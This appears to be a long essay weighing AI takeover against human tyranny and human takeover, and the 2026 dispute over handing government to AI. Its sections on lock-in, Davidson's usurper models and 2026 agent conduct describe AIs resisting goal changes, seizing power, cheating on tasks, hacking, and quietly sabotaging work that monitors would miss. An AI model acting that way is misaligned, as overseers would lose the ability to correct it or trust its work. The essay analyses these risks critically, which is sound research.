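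The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, a term he uses for both extinction and perpetual oppression. He thinks it is practically possible to build AI systems capable of this by then, and that competition will lead people to build them. Since alignment seems to be a hard technical problem and many groups may attempt it, he argues that some of these systems will be misaligned. They would then try to gain power over humanity, because that power would be useful for a wide range of goals.

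Any of the four steps in his argument could be wrong, and their probabilities multiply. If each step had an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, the conclusion would have about a 41 percent chance, which is still a high chance of a permanent loss.

People disempowered by an AI could still live comfortably. An AI with a mild concern for people might feed them, cure their diseases and otherwise leave them alone. Many people already have almost no influence over their rulers, and a political prisoner might gladly exchange a human dictator for an AI that left him alone. If the AI were of this kind, the claim that it could hardly do worse may well be true for someone in his position.

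But comfort would last only as long as the AI had reasons to provide it. A say in government is valuable partly because it protects other things, including survival. The economist Amartya Sen observed in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy, and argued that this is because a government that must face voters and a free press has a strong reason to prevent one. In China in 1959, people had no way to make the government lower its grain quotas. Disempowered people would likewise have no way to stop the AI if it found another use for the land that fed them.

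### Lasting mass suffering

The worst outcome is a world in which huge numbers of people live in misery they cannot escape, even by dying. An AI that was indifferent to how people felt would have little reason to bring this about, since miserable people use as much food and space as contented ones. It would need some reason to keep people alive.

A misaligned AI might treat people badly for several reasons. It might want something from them, just as people keep billions of chickens in crowded sheds for eggs and meat. Training could also give it a distorted interest in people. For example, an AI that developers had rewarded for winning approval might fill the world with people, or copies of people, who did nothing but praise it. Greenblatt also mentions that an AI might hurt or threaten people to extract something from another party that cares about them.

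Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want to harm people, and he gives no separate figure for outcomes worse than death. But the possibility of such outcomes complicates the hopeful case. An AI that cares more about people is less likely to let them all die, but if it cares about them in the wrong way, it may keep them alive in conditions worse than death.

On the invented scale used earlier, extinction scores 0 and the worst human regimes score 10. Lasting torment would score far below 0. Suppose an AI has an 89 percent chance of governing at 20, a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, and a 1 percent chance of causing torment that scores −1,000. The chance of torment lowers the expected score from about 18 to about 8, which is below the score of the worst human regimes.

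Such an extreme score is reasonable because of how long the rule could last. The Khmer Rouge ruled some seven or eight million people for less than four years, or about 28 million person-years. A century of similar rule over 8.3 billion people would come to 830 billion person-years, nearly 30,000 times as much. Multiplying a guessed, tiny probability by an enormous harm gives a number that deserves little weight, but it would be just as unreasonable to set the probability at zero because the outcome is unpleasant to think about.

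### Why human tyrannies end

Human tyrants die, and their successors are often milder. In *What the Future Holds*, published by Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao's. Caplan thinks the best that can be said for such regimes is that the main ones ended fairly soon.

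Tyrants also fall when people rebel or when those who carry out their orders stop obeying. Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power in Romania in December 1989, within days of his army changing sides. Others fall when they lose wars. The Allies destroyed Hitler's government after it had ruled for twelve years, and a Vietnamese invasion drove the Khmer Rouge from power in 1979.

Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. He thinks succession is the key to how long they last. To survive, a regime must keep producing leaders as ruthless as its founders, but as long as freer and richer countries exist, future leaders will see them and may lose faith in their own system. A participant in an Econlib book club summarised Caplan's account of the collapse of Soviet communism as a "loss of nerve" among the rulers after Stalin, ending with Gorbachev. Caplan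 therefore fears anything that solves the problem of succession, and any movement towards a world government, which would leave leaders no freer country to compare with their own.

One estimate, reported by Econlib (2008), gives a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours puts the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at under 1 percent. Both estimates are mainly about human dictators, who would have to conquer much of the world and then overcome resistance, rivals and their own mortality. If people hand power to a single AI, or lose it to one, most of these obstacles will already have been removed.

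An AI ruler would not grow old. It could use machines as soldiers, police and clerks, so no person could refuse its orders. It could find rebels before they met by using cameras and software to watch people and read every message. If it governed the whole world, there would be no foreign army to defeat it. North Korea's ruling family has held power since 1948 with much weaker tools, although it still has to persuade generals to obey.

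### How an AI could keep its goals for ever

Researchers use the term "lock-in" for a state of the world that its inhabitants can no longer change. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, concludes that institutions run by AI with human-level or greater abilities could probably pursue almost any fixed set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

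Part of their case rests on digital error correction. Suppose a computer stores a goal as a string of ones and zeros, and each digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping by accident in a year. If the computer keeps three copies and resets each digit to the majority value once a year, a digit goes wrong only when at least two copies of it flip in the same year, a chance of about 3 in a million. With five copies, the chance is about 1 in 100 million. Adding more copies can make it as low as anyone likes, and no human institution has been able to copy its founders' intentions so exactly.

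Keeping a goal's text unchanged does not preserve the goal if later systems interpret the text differently. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of a research paper on the same problem, describes how a ruler could prevent this by storing copies of the original AI in several places. The ruler would periodically reload the original AI to check whether newer systems still follow the original goals, much as Americans could settle every constitutional dispute if they could still ask Madison and Hamilton.

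A misaligned AI might resist changes to its goals without anyone telling it to. By MIRI's reasoning, any such change would make it less likely to achieve the goals it already has. If it succeeded, the people it governed would live under a mistake made during training that nobody could correct.

Permanence greatly changes the comparison with human tyrants. On the invented scale, suppose a human tyranny scores 10 for thirty years and then gives way to average government, at 50. The average over a thousand years is about 49. An AI that scores 30 throughout would score three times as high as the tyrant during the tyranny, but over the thousand years the tyranny and its aftermath would be much better than the AI's rule.

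80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes what Ord calls an enforced dystopia, a world that oppressors keep in place against the wishes of its inhabitants. Ord puts such a world in the same category as extinction if it destroys almost all of humanity's potential, even if it eventually ends. By that standard, an AI could cause a catastrophe as large as extinction without killing anyone.

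Any lock-in might be incomplete. Several AIs with different goals might fight or compete, and their rivalry could keep changing the world in ways none of them chose. The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, points out that a power that dominated the Earth would still face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so the lock-in would not last for ever. That is a fair point, but competition so far off would be of little use to people living before then. Competition between AIs is a more serious reason for doubt, though it would not necessarily restore human control.

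### Reasons to expect something milder

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, accepts that an AI determined to maximise one thing would want to control everything, but doubts that developers would build such a system. She argues that an AI could plan how to increase Walmart's profits without ever considering whether to manipulate everyone's brain, because it would behave like someone doing a job. Its goals might also be short-term, like those of a chess player who cares most about winning the current game and does not stop to accumulate resources for better chess in a century.

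She also questions whether superior intelligence would be enough for an AI to take over. People are powerful mostly because they share knowledge and cooperate in large numbers. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century. An AI somewhat cleverer than a person is therefore unlikely to outdo a whole society.

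Some of this is now out of date. In 2022 Grace could imagine an economy in which most AI systems transformed text or images without trying to achieve anything. Since then, as Yudkowsky and colleagues describe, companies have sold agents that work through hours-long programming tasks by themselves. But her point about time horizons still holds, because an agent that works for hours is very different from one with plans for the next thousand years.

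Newer sceptics focus on the obstacles an AI would face in the physical world. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, an AI secretly releases a dozen biological weapons, kills most people within hours and sends drones after the survivors. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), the physicist and science-fiction writer Kaveh objects that such stories contain tens of thousands of words on computer science but only a few vague paragraphs on the killing. Kaveh argues that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, that nobody could prepare a worldwide attack without being noticed, and that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee a way to win.

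Kaveh's objection is a good reason to doubt extinction by 2030. It is much less reassuring about an AI that already governs, which would not need to hide its factories or hurry. The same is true of Grace's point about society, because a ruler can use everyone else's knowledge and labour. Both are reasons to think a takeover is less likely, but the argument for AI rule assumes that an AI is already in power and is about whether people should mind.

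Another objection comes from economists' theories of war. In a forum discussion of Dung's paper, one critic argued that war usually brings greater losses than a negotiated settlement, whether or not the two sides share any values, so AIs should prefer to compromise with people. Fearon's reasoning about the disputed province supports this up to a point, but the terms of a settlement depend on each side's chance of winning. If an AI had a 99 percent chance of taking a province worth 100, and would lose 1 in the fighting, it could expect to gain 98 from war and would have no reason to accept less. People could avoid the war by giving up 98 and keeping 2. Another participant asked how people could know that a stronger AI would keep even that agreement, and nobody in the discussion had a convincing answer.

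Grace's most relevant objection is that an AI's goals might be only slightly wrong. People's values differ, yet most people would not regard a future shaped by someone else's values as a disaster. An AI whose values fell within the range of human values might be no worse than a human stranger. She notes that AI trained on photographs learned to draw convincing faces and almost never leaves out the nose. If AI learned human values as well as it learned faces, its mistakes might be small. The comparison is incomplete, because anyone can see when a face has no nose, whereas an AI that only pretended to share human values could look exactly like one that did.

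Someone persuaded by these objections could reasonably think that Greenblatt's 25 percent is ten times too high. The chance of extinction after a takeover would then be 2.5 percent, which is still slightly above the basic break-even, even without counting people who die in a takeover that humanity survives.

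## A careful defence: AI takeover against human takeover

People who say that an AI could hardly do worse seldom specify what they are comparing it with. Tom Davidson, who studies seizures of power at Forethought, an AI research centre in Oxford, compares an AI takeover with a human takeover, in which one person or a small group uses AI to gain decisive power over the world. He worries about both, but in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025) he leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad.

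He posted the essay as rough notes on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. A revised version, Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, keeps the tentative conclusion.

The human ruler Davidson has in mind would be more powerful than any past dictator. When he discussed such takeovers with 80,000 Hours, the interviewer Rob Wiblin pointed out that even Vladimir Putin cannot collect the taxes or hold the army's guns himself. Putin needs many people to cooperate, so he has to care what some of them think. A ruler whose AI systems did all this work would not depend on people in this way.

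Davidson thinks such a takeover could begin inside an AI company. Hundreds of people now help build a leading model, and any of them might notice and report an attempt to tamper with it. If AI systems replaced those people, one person at the top could tell the systems what values to give the next model. That person could also make the model secretly loyal to him or her, and the model could pass that loyalty on to systems it later helped build for armies and governments.

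### Why an AI might have better values than a person

Davidson first compares ordinary people with ordinary AI systems. He says people fall far short of their own moral standards, while the models of early 2025 struck him as humble, cooperative and kind.

Davidson attributes the difference to how humans and AIs are shaped. Evolution favoured people who were selfish whenever they could get away with it, and cruelty was often an advantage. People also learn from experience that they can get away with small selfish acts, because nobody can watch them constantly or read their thoughts. Developers have much more control over an AI. They first train it on a vast amount of text, which includes plenty of human malice, but then reward it for answers that seem helpful, honest and harmless. They can record everything it does and read much of its written reasoning. Davidson expects developers to sometimes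 reward bad behaviour by mistake, but he thinks no human has ever received so much encouragement to be good.

This better explains why chatbots are polite than whether they are good, because a model that cares about people and one that merely produces caring answers can earn the same reward. Davidson seems to have noticed the problem. He first wrote that developers only ever reward AIs for being nice and helpful, then revised the essay to say that they reward AIs for "appearing" so.

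He also doubts that training will keep favouring kindness as much as it has. Companies increasingly train models on tasks that a computer can score, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests. That kind of training strengthens whatever makes an AI productive. Davidson's examples include a drive to make progress minute by minute and an aversion to seeing that a task is running late. These traits aren't wicked, but an AI with little else might fill the future with well-run projects of no value to anyone.

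The mixture would probably differ between industries. An AI counsellor would get a lot of training in kindness, and an AI that manages a warehouse might get very little. Davidson suggests training coding agents inside a simulated company, where they would sometimes earn rewards for treating colleagues and customers well.

### Who would actually seize power

Very few people would overthrow every government on Earth if they had the chance, and those who would are unlikely to be typical. An AI that did so would be unusual too, since its developers would have tried to prevent it. Davidson therefore argues that we should compare the humans and AIs that would actually seize power, which could reverse the ranking we would get from comparing typical humans with typical AIs.

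People know much less about the values of future AIs than about human values. Most humans like friendship, love and games, and the range of human character is fairly familiar. An AI's possible values might be better than a person's on average but vary much more widely, and some could be dreadful.

Suppose moral character follows a bell curve, or normal distribution. Humans have an average of 0 and a standard deviation, which measures spread, of 1. AIs have a better average, 1, but a standard deviation of 3. Anyone who scores below −1 would seize power given the chance, and nobody else would. For a curve with average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the average score of those below a cut-off *c* is

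*μ* − *σ* × *φ*(*z*)/*Φ*(*z*), where *z* = (*c* − *μ*)/*σ*.

Here *φ*(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and *Φ*(*z*) is the share of the area under it to the left of *z*. For humans, *z* is −1 and the ratio *φ*/*Φ* is about 1.53. For AIs, *z* is −0.67 and the ratio is about 1.27, which the formula multiplies by 3.

| | Humans | AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the whole group | 0 | 1 |
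| Share that would seize power | 16 percent | 25 percent |
| Average of those that would | −1.5 | −2.8 |

Someone who knew only the averages for all AIs and all humans would prefer to be ruled by an AI, even though the AIs that would take power are much worse than the humans who would.

The human curve describes real differences between people, while the AI curve mostly describes ignorance about how AI will turn out. A company can run a million copies of one model with the same values, so the world might get a single draw from the AI curve and have to accept the result.

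The result also depends on the cut-off. Surely far fewer than one person in six would try to become a world dictator. If only the worst person in every thousand would seize power, the human average would be about −3.4, worse than the AI average of −2.8. Davidson suspects that the selection among humans could be very strong. He expects a usurper to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). Humans also torment people out of sadism or for revenge, and an AI with strange goals would have neither motive.

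He sees one reason to expect the human to behave better. People with these traits often mistreat others to get ahead, and a world ruler with no rivals and unlimited wealth has less reason to do so.

### Disobedience without bad values

Davidson's main reply to the bell-curve argument is that whether an AI takes over depends more on its corrigibility, meaning its willingness to accept correction, than on its goals. An AI that wanted only to cure malaria might still take over the world if it had no respect for laws or people's freedom, because power would help it to cure malaria. An AI with worthless goals would leave people in charge if it always accepted their corrections. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that training in corrigibility had failed, but Davidson thinks it would be only moderate evidence that training in good values had failed too, since one might be harder to instil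 than the other.

The toy example can show how much this matters. Suppose that the least corrigible quarter of AIs and the least law-abiding sixth of humans seize power, whatever their values. The outcome then depends on the correlation between disobedience and bad values. At 0 the two are unrelated, and at 1 the most disobedient are always the worst. The correlation multiplies the second term of the formula, which gives these averages:

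| Correlation | Human usurpers | AI usurpers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0.6 | −0.9 | −1.3 |
| 1 | −1.5 | −2.8 |

The two groups are equally bad on average when the correlation is about 0.44, and the AIs are better when it is lower. The correlation could also differ between the groups. Davidson expects a world roughly like one in which contempt for the law and callousness usually go together in humans, with a correlation of 0.8, but have a correlation of only 0.3 in AIs. In that case, the human usurpers average −1.2 and the AIs −0.1.

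Nobody has measured this correlation for AIs that could take over the world. It might be high, because the same company trains a model in both corrigibility and values, with similar methods and under the same commercial pressure. A company that failed badly at one would probably not have done well at the other. Davidson accepts that a takeover would be some evidence of worse values, and the dispute is over how strong that evidence is.

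He also doubts that an AI would want anything very alien. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both people and AIs learn, and that developers will be trying hard to make AIs care about good things. He considers whether an AI's values might change as it learned more. A thousand years ago, he notes, people might have said that only God was good, a morality that did not survive later discoveries. But human values could change in the same way if humans stayed in charge.

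Finally, he expects an AI ruler to be more competent than a human one, and so less likely to make a disastrous mistake, for instance when someone threatens it. He calls this "a very big deal", but it seems to be one of his weaker points. He concedes that a human who followed AI advice could do equally well, and the human in his comparison used a very capable AI to take over the world, so still has it to consult.

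### Objections from LessWrong

Readers argued at length under the original post, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers of the scenario *AI 2027*, complained that people were reading "might be worse" as "will be worse on average". After reading Davidson's arguments, he thought a human takeover would probably be better on average, though with significant uncertainty. He recalled that he and others had reached the same view when they considered the question before.

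Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thought Davidson was right only if alignment is easy, because then even an AI that escaped control would probably have picked up decent values. If alignment is hard, the values of an AI capable of taking over could be almost anything. Hubinger expected companies to rely more on training that rewards results, as OpenAI had done with its model o1, and he thought this would make alignment much harder.

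In the toy example, Hubinger's objection lowers the average for all AIs. If that average were −2 instead of 1, AI usurpers would score −2, worse than any human average in the table, even if disobedience had nothing to do with bad values. Davidson's reply about corrigibility therefore helps only if AI values are good to begin with.

Hubinger returned to the question in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. If developers can detect and evaluate misalignment, he thinks alignment is about as hard as building a steam engine, and he expects them to solve it. But he says it could still be as hard as the Apollo programme, and that little evidence so far rules this out.

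Another reader disputed the claim that an AI's goals would be recognisable. Training often instils a different goal from the intended one, and the reader saw no reason why people should find that goal familiar. One example was a system that learned to identify rulers instead of tumours. The example supports Davidson's claim that the goals would be recognisable, because a ruler is an ordinary human concept. But it undermines his hope that they would be broadly good. An AI could let patients die by devoting the world's hospitals to finding rulers, even though anyone could understand that goal.

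The same reader argued that an AI is much more likely than a human to cause human extinction. Almost no competent person wants everyone dead, and most of what people want, from love to fearful obedience, requires other people. Someone replied that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler needed millions of Germans to cooperate, and he might have killed nearly everyone if machines could have replaced them. A dictator might also come to prefer AI companions.

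Davidson himself says little about extinction, beyond noting that some humans may not mind it.

Several readers thought a human takeover would be easier to recover from, because a human ruler can die or have a change of heart. Davidson's defenders answered that the ruler would ask an AI how to hold on to power, and perhaps how to live for ever. In a later debate on the forum, one participant argued that completely secure power would improve most people. On this view, past tyrants were cruel largely because they were greedy, misinformed or afraid of rivals. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have none of these problems, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. An opponent compared such a ruler to a three-year-old who gets everything they ask for and never has to grow up.

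The readers also disagreed about how much a chatbot's good behaviour proves. One said that Claude, Anthropic's model, is a fictional character that the underlying AI creates to suit its instructions. Another answered that someone who plays a part in every relevant situation has become that person. That would be a good answer if we had seen how AI behaves in every relevant situation, but no AI has yet ruled the world.

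### An earlier test of which AIs deserve control

Before Davidson, the safety researcher Paul Christiano had asked whether a future under a misaligned AI might have some value, in his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* He wanted to know which AIs would be "good successors" to humanity. He counted an AI as a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI.

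This standard is far more demanding than that of someone who says an AI could hardly do worse than Stalin. If a future with an aligned AI is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor must be worth at least 90.

Christiano was also thinking mostly about what an AI would do with the rest of the universe, and much less about how it would treat people on Earth. An AI could pass his test by filling distant galaxies with happy and interesting beings, even if it had treated the present population badly.

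Christiano warned against trusting an AI out of sympathy. People who expect to be happy with whatever AI chooses to do tend to think of it as humanity's child, but he thought a company was an equally accurate comparison. An automated PepsiCo might spread through space pursuing some equivalent of profit. Developers could also make an AI very good at seeming human, so that anyone who doubted it looked heartless. He distinguished whether an AI's welfare matters from whether its wishes are good, so people might have a duty to treat an AI decently without having a duty to let it control the world.

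He thought that some misaligned AIs would pass. In one argument, he imagined a simulation of Earth that runs until evolution produces a civilisation like ours, which then receives control of the real world. Nobody would have designed its members to want what we want, but they would have developed their values in much the same way we did. He guessed, with great uncertainty, that the value of misaligned AIs' own futures might make up for about a quarter of what people would lose by failing to align AI, but said more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90 percent.

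*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a later essay that quotes Christiano, suggests that many people dismiss such futures because they picture a "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. Davidson has similar doubts about alien values. But Christiano strongly preferred an aligned AI to a misaligned one, even one that was probably a good successor. With an aligned AI, people could take their time deciding what they wanted and could still hand over control later.

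### How AI agents behaved in 2026

Davidson based his view of AI character on the chatbots of early 2025. AI companies have since deployed far more agents, and AI's record is worse. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe OpenAI agents that hacked other companies and cheated on tasks, behaviour that was hardly humble or cooperative towards people.

This behaviour could come from the drives that Davidson thought training on automated tasks would strengthen. It also fits his distinction between corrigibility and values, because an agent can break into a computer to finish a job without wishing anyone harm. The cheating is harder to reconcile with his optimism, because honesty is one of the main things developers try to teach.

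An AI could also misbehave out of something like conscience. For example, a model with ethical doubts about a task might deliberately do it badly, without telling anyone, instead of refusing.

A supporter of Davidson could take some encouragement from such a case, because the model would have recognisably human scruples and lack only the willingness to act on them openly. But it would still be dangerous to put in power. If a civil servant quietly botched a policy they disapproved of instead of openly resigning, ministers would be left believing that the policy itself was at fault. An AI that deceives people for reasons it considers good might also take over for such reasons.

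Davidson expects developers to be able to watch an AI much more closely than society can watch a person. Such monitoring would help less against quiet sabotage than against open disobedience, because deliberately bad work can look just like an honest failure.

None of this shows that the average model behaves worse than the average person. Reports of misbehaviour leave out the routine tasks that agents complete honestly, and human employees also lie and do bad work on projects they dislike. But Davidson's comparison is about the AIs that would seize power, so the exceptions matter more than the average.

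### What follows if Davidson is right

Even if Davidson is entirely right, he has shown only that an AI takeover would be less bad than rule by a human dictator whom nobody could disobey. Most people do not live under such a dictator, and stopping an AI takeover would not automatically produce one. The popular argument is a comparison between AI and the governments people have had, so his ranking is almost irrelevant to it. Both takeovers could be terrible, and Davidson presents both as dangers to avoid.

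One LessWrong reader made the more practical point that someone deciding whether to work on alignment needs to know how the average world with human-controlled AI compares with the average world under AI control. Alignment carries a risk, because an AI that reliably obeys its owner is what a would-be dictator needs, but it also makes much better outcomes possible.

On the invented scale used earlier, suppose an AI takeover scores 8, a human takeover 5 and average government 50. If *p* is the chance that human-controlled AI leads to a human takeover, and average government continues otherwise, the expected score is 50 − 45*p*, which is higher than 8 unless *p* is above about 93 percent. Someone could agree with Davidson's ranking and still much prefer AI that humans control, even if they thought a human takeover more likely than not.

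If the dictator is a sadist who torments people for pleasure, and a human takeover therefore scores −100, the break-even value of *p* falls to 28 percent. This is the most troubling part of Davidson's case, and a good reason to worry about who controls powerful AI. It hardly justifies welcoming a misaligned AI, though, because people can try to prevent both takeovers, often by the same means. For instance, better security makes it harder for a dictator to steal a model and for the model to escape.

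## The 2026 dispute over handing government to a trustworthy AI

In October 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander, whose blog many AI researchers read, published *Against Against Handover*, which considers deliberately giving an AI control of the world. The essay is about an aligned AI, so it doesn't rely on the weakest premise of the popular argument. By the end of November, leaders of three AI companies were publicly arguing about the same idea.

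The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that Alexander separates two views that critics tend to confuse. Successionists think AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth, even if this overrides human interests. Almost everyone in AI safety rejects this view. Handoverists put human interests first but think aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests best, which Alexander finds plausible.

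### The state as a service provider

Handoverists see the state as a service provider. People pay taxes and obey laws in return for courts, roads and protection from violence. If something else could provide all this better, they should switch to it, as they would switch banks, and it shouldn't matter that the new provider is a machine. This argument doesn't depend on human disasters like Stalin's rule or the Somme, so it would apply even to Denmark, if an AI could run the country better than the Danes do.

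Alexander describes five forms that a handover might take: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Most of the names come from politics. Turkey's army, which long saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic, let elected governments rule but overthrew several. A president usually shares power with a legislature and leaves when the term ends, while a parliament divides power among its members. In political philosophy, a "night-watchman state" only protects people from force and fraud.

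If the designs resemble their namesakes, they differ in how much the AI would do and in whether anyone could remove it. A president can lose an election. A night watchman would leave people alone most of the time, but nobody could dismiss it if it held all the weapons.

The scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, thinks Alexander favours the fifth version. In the passage she quotes, he imagines that people have built a godlike AI and determined "to our own satisfaction" that it is fully aligned. He would then rather let it choose a direction for humanity, and suggests asking it to "arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo wonders how anyone could determine that such an AI was benevolent.

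The comparison with a service provider also has a gap, because nobody could switch to another provider after handing the world to a godlike AI. A bank behaves better because it knows customers can move their money if its service gets worse. So the reason for switching to a better provider is also a reason to keep the ability to switch again. Alexander could answer that a fully aligned AI would never need replacing, or would step down if people really wanted it to. That answer works only if people are right that the AI is fully aligned.

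### What a driving record can prove

Madison Mills of Axios reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026) that supporters of handover often compare it to self-driving cars. They say that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, or not at all. By the same reasoning, if an AI had proved better than every human at curing disease or averting disasters, it would be foolish, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control.

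The word "demonstrably" matters here. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove they were no deadlier than human drivers. Americans were dying in car crashes at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. If a fleet had the same death rate *r*, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be about *e*^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 percent at about 275 million miles. A fleet that drove that far without killing anyone would therefore have shown, with 95 percent confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A company with thousands of cars can drive that far, and it can learn from minor crashes much sooner.

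For a world government, the same calculation calls for an impossible test. Someone would need to observe about 124 separate worlds under AI rule, with no extinctions, to show with 95 percent confidence that an AI government's chance of killing everyone was below 2.4 percent, the level at which it would break even with a century of human misrule, as calculated earlier. There is only one world, and its inhabitants could not learn from their own extinction.

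A driving record has other advantages. Everyone agrees that a crash is a failure, and humans drive on the same roads, which gives a fair baseline. Regulators can also take the cars off the road after a failure. In October 2023 a self-driving car owned by Cruise dragged a woman along a San Francisco street, and within weeks California suspended the company's permits.

Governments could collect some evidence of this kind about AI. A city might let an AI run its buses for ten years, then its budget, and compare the results with those of similar cities. Such trials would reveal a good deal about the AI's competence but much less about how it would behave once nobody could overrule it, because a misaligned AI that wanted power would also have reason to run the buses well.

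The passenger in a self-driving car chooses the destination, but a government has to choose a country's goals. A safety record cannot settle whether, for example, a country should accept slower growth to protect its forests.

### Axios's report and Amodei's denial

The wider dispute peaked on 25 November, when Axios published Mills's report. People familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic told her that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Mills also mentioned an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson told her that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often advocated human control of AI, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

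Mills wrote that the employees favoured surrendering "some decision-making power", but Axios's headline referred to the much larger step of "surrendering human free will". Amodei replied to the larger claim the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he believed it. But he also rejected government by AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared the question to old arguments for autocracy. He said that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. Axios told Castro that it stood by the report.

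Amodei mainly distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it do a particular task from beginning to end. A follow-up article, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), reports that his examples of tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He thought more autonomy for AI was clearly desirable in many such cases and would save many lives, though companies might need to slow or stop some uses that threatened jobs.

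Most of the earlier remarks that critics cite against him fit this distinction. In February 2026 he said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", which could easily mean surgery or driving. A 2024 prediction sounds worse in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), which quotes him as saying that AI systems will be "the leaders" and will order humans around. Mills explains, as that report does not, that the prediction was about research, where an AI might one day direct the work as a professor now directs graduate students.

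A remark in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to classify. It describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, but he presented this as one possibility and added that the distribution could derive from human values. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions, which is the opposite of what they should do according to the service-provider argument.

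Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer that Amodei supports handover, based on his writing and on much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Parekh mentions one such leader, co-founder Tom Brown, who said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover, with a higher share inside the companies. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published her essay, so her estimate deserves little weight. Colleagues' opinions are also weak evidence of what Amodei believes, especially since a person can expect a handover without wanting one.

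Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, came to the opposite conclusion in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026). He found that the denial matched Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing to an exception was a slide from a 2023 presentation, and he doubted that the company had fully approved it. The public record seems to support Amodei on this point, though it can't show what he privately expects.

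A harder problem for Amodei is that delegating many separate tasks can add up to handing over control. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September, and that each version of the model speeds up work on the next. Amodei says it would not be safe for Claude to build successive models entirely by itself, but he has not said where the limit should be. A company could have good reasons for handing over each task in a department and still end up with a manager who approves whatever the AI proposes, because nobody left understands the work well enough to object.

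His rivals' statements were firmer but no more precise. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" and said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their control over the future was a terrible sales pitch. Amodei accused unnamed competitors of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. The accusation had some basis, since all these companies sell AI that works with less and less supervision. Everyone involved also had commercial reasons to sound reassuring, including Anthropic, which had gone public a week earlier.

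### Good results and the right to rule

Amodei's remark about autocracy relies on an old objection, that a ruler can produce better results than anyone else and still have no right to rule. Denmark is very well governed, and its civil servants might run Italy better than Italians do. Hardly anyone thinks this gives Denmark a right to govern Italy, or that Italians who resisted a Danish occupation would be misjudging how well Denmark would run their public services.

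The philosopher David Estlund examined this objection in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He accepts that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people may know better which ones those are. But he denies that knowing better gives anyone authority. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks the would-be expert ruler. In his view, power over other people needs a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view among them, and people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are.

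John Danaher, a philosopher at the University of Galway, applied Estlund's reasoning to computers in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He argued that as governments rely more on algorithms, people will find it harder to take part in, or even understand, the decisions that bind them. Governments could limit their use of algorithms, but would then lose the benefits. People could instead try to keep up by working more closely with machines. Danaher doubted that either approach would succeed without sacrificing other things people value in public decisions.

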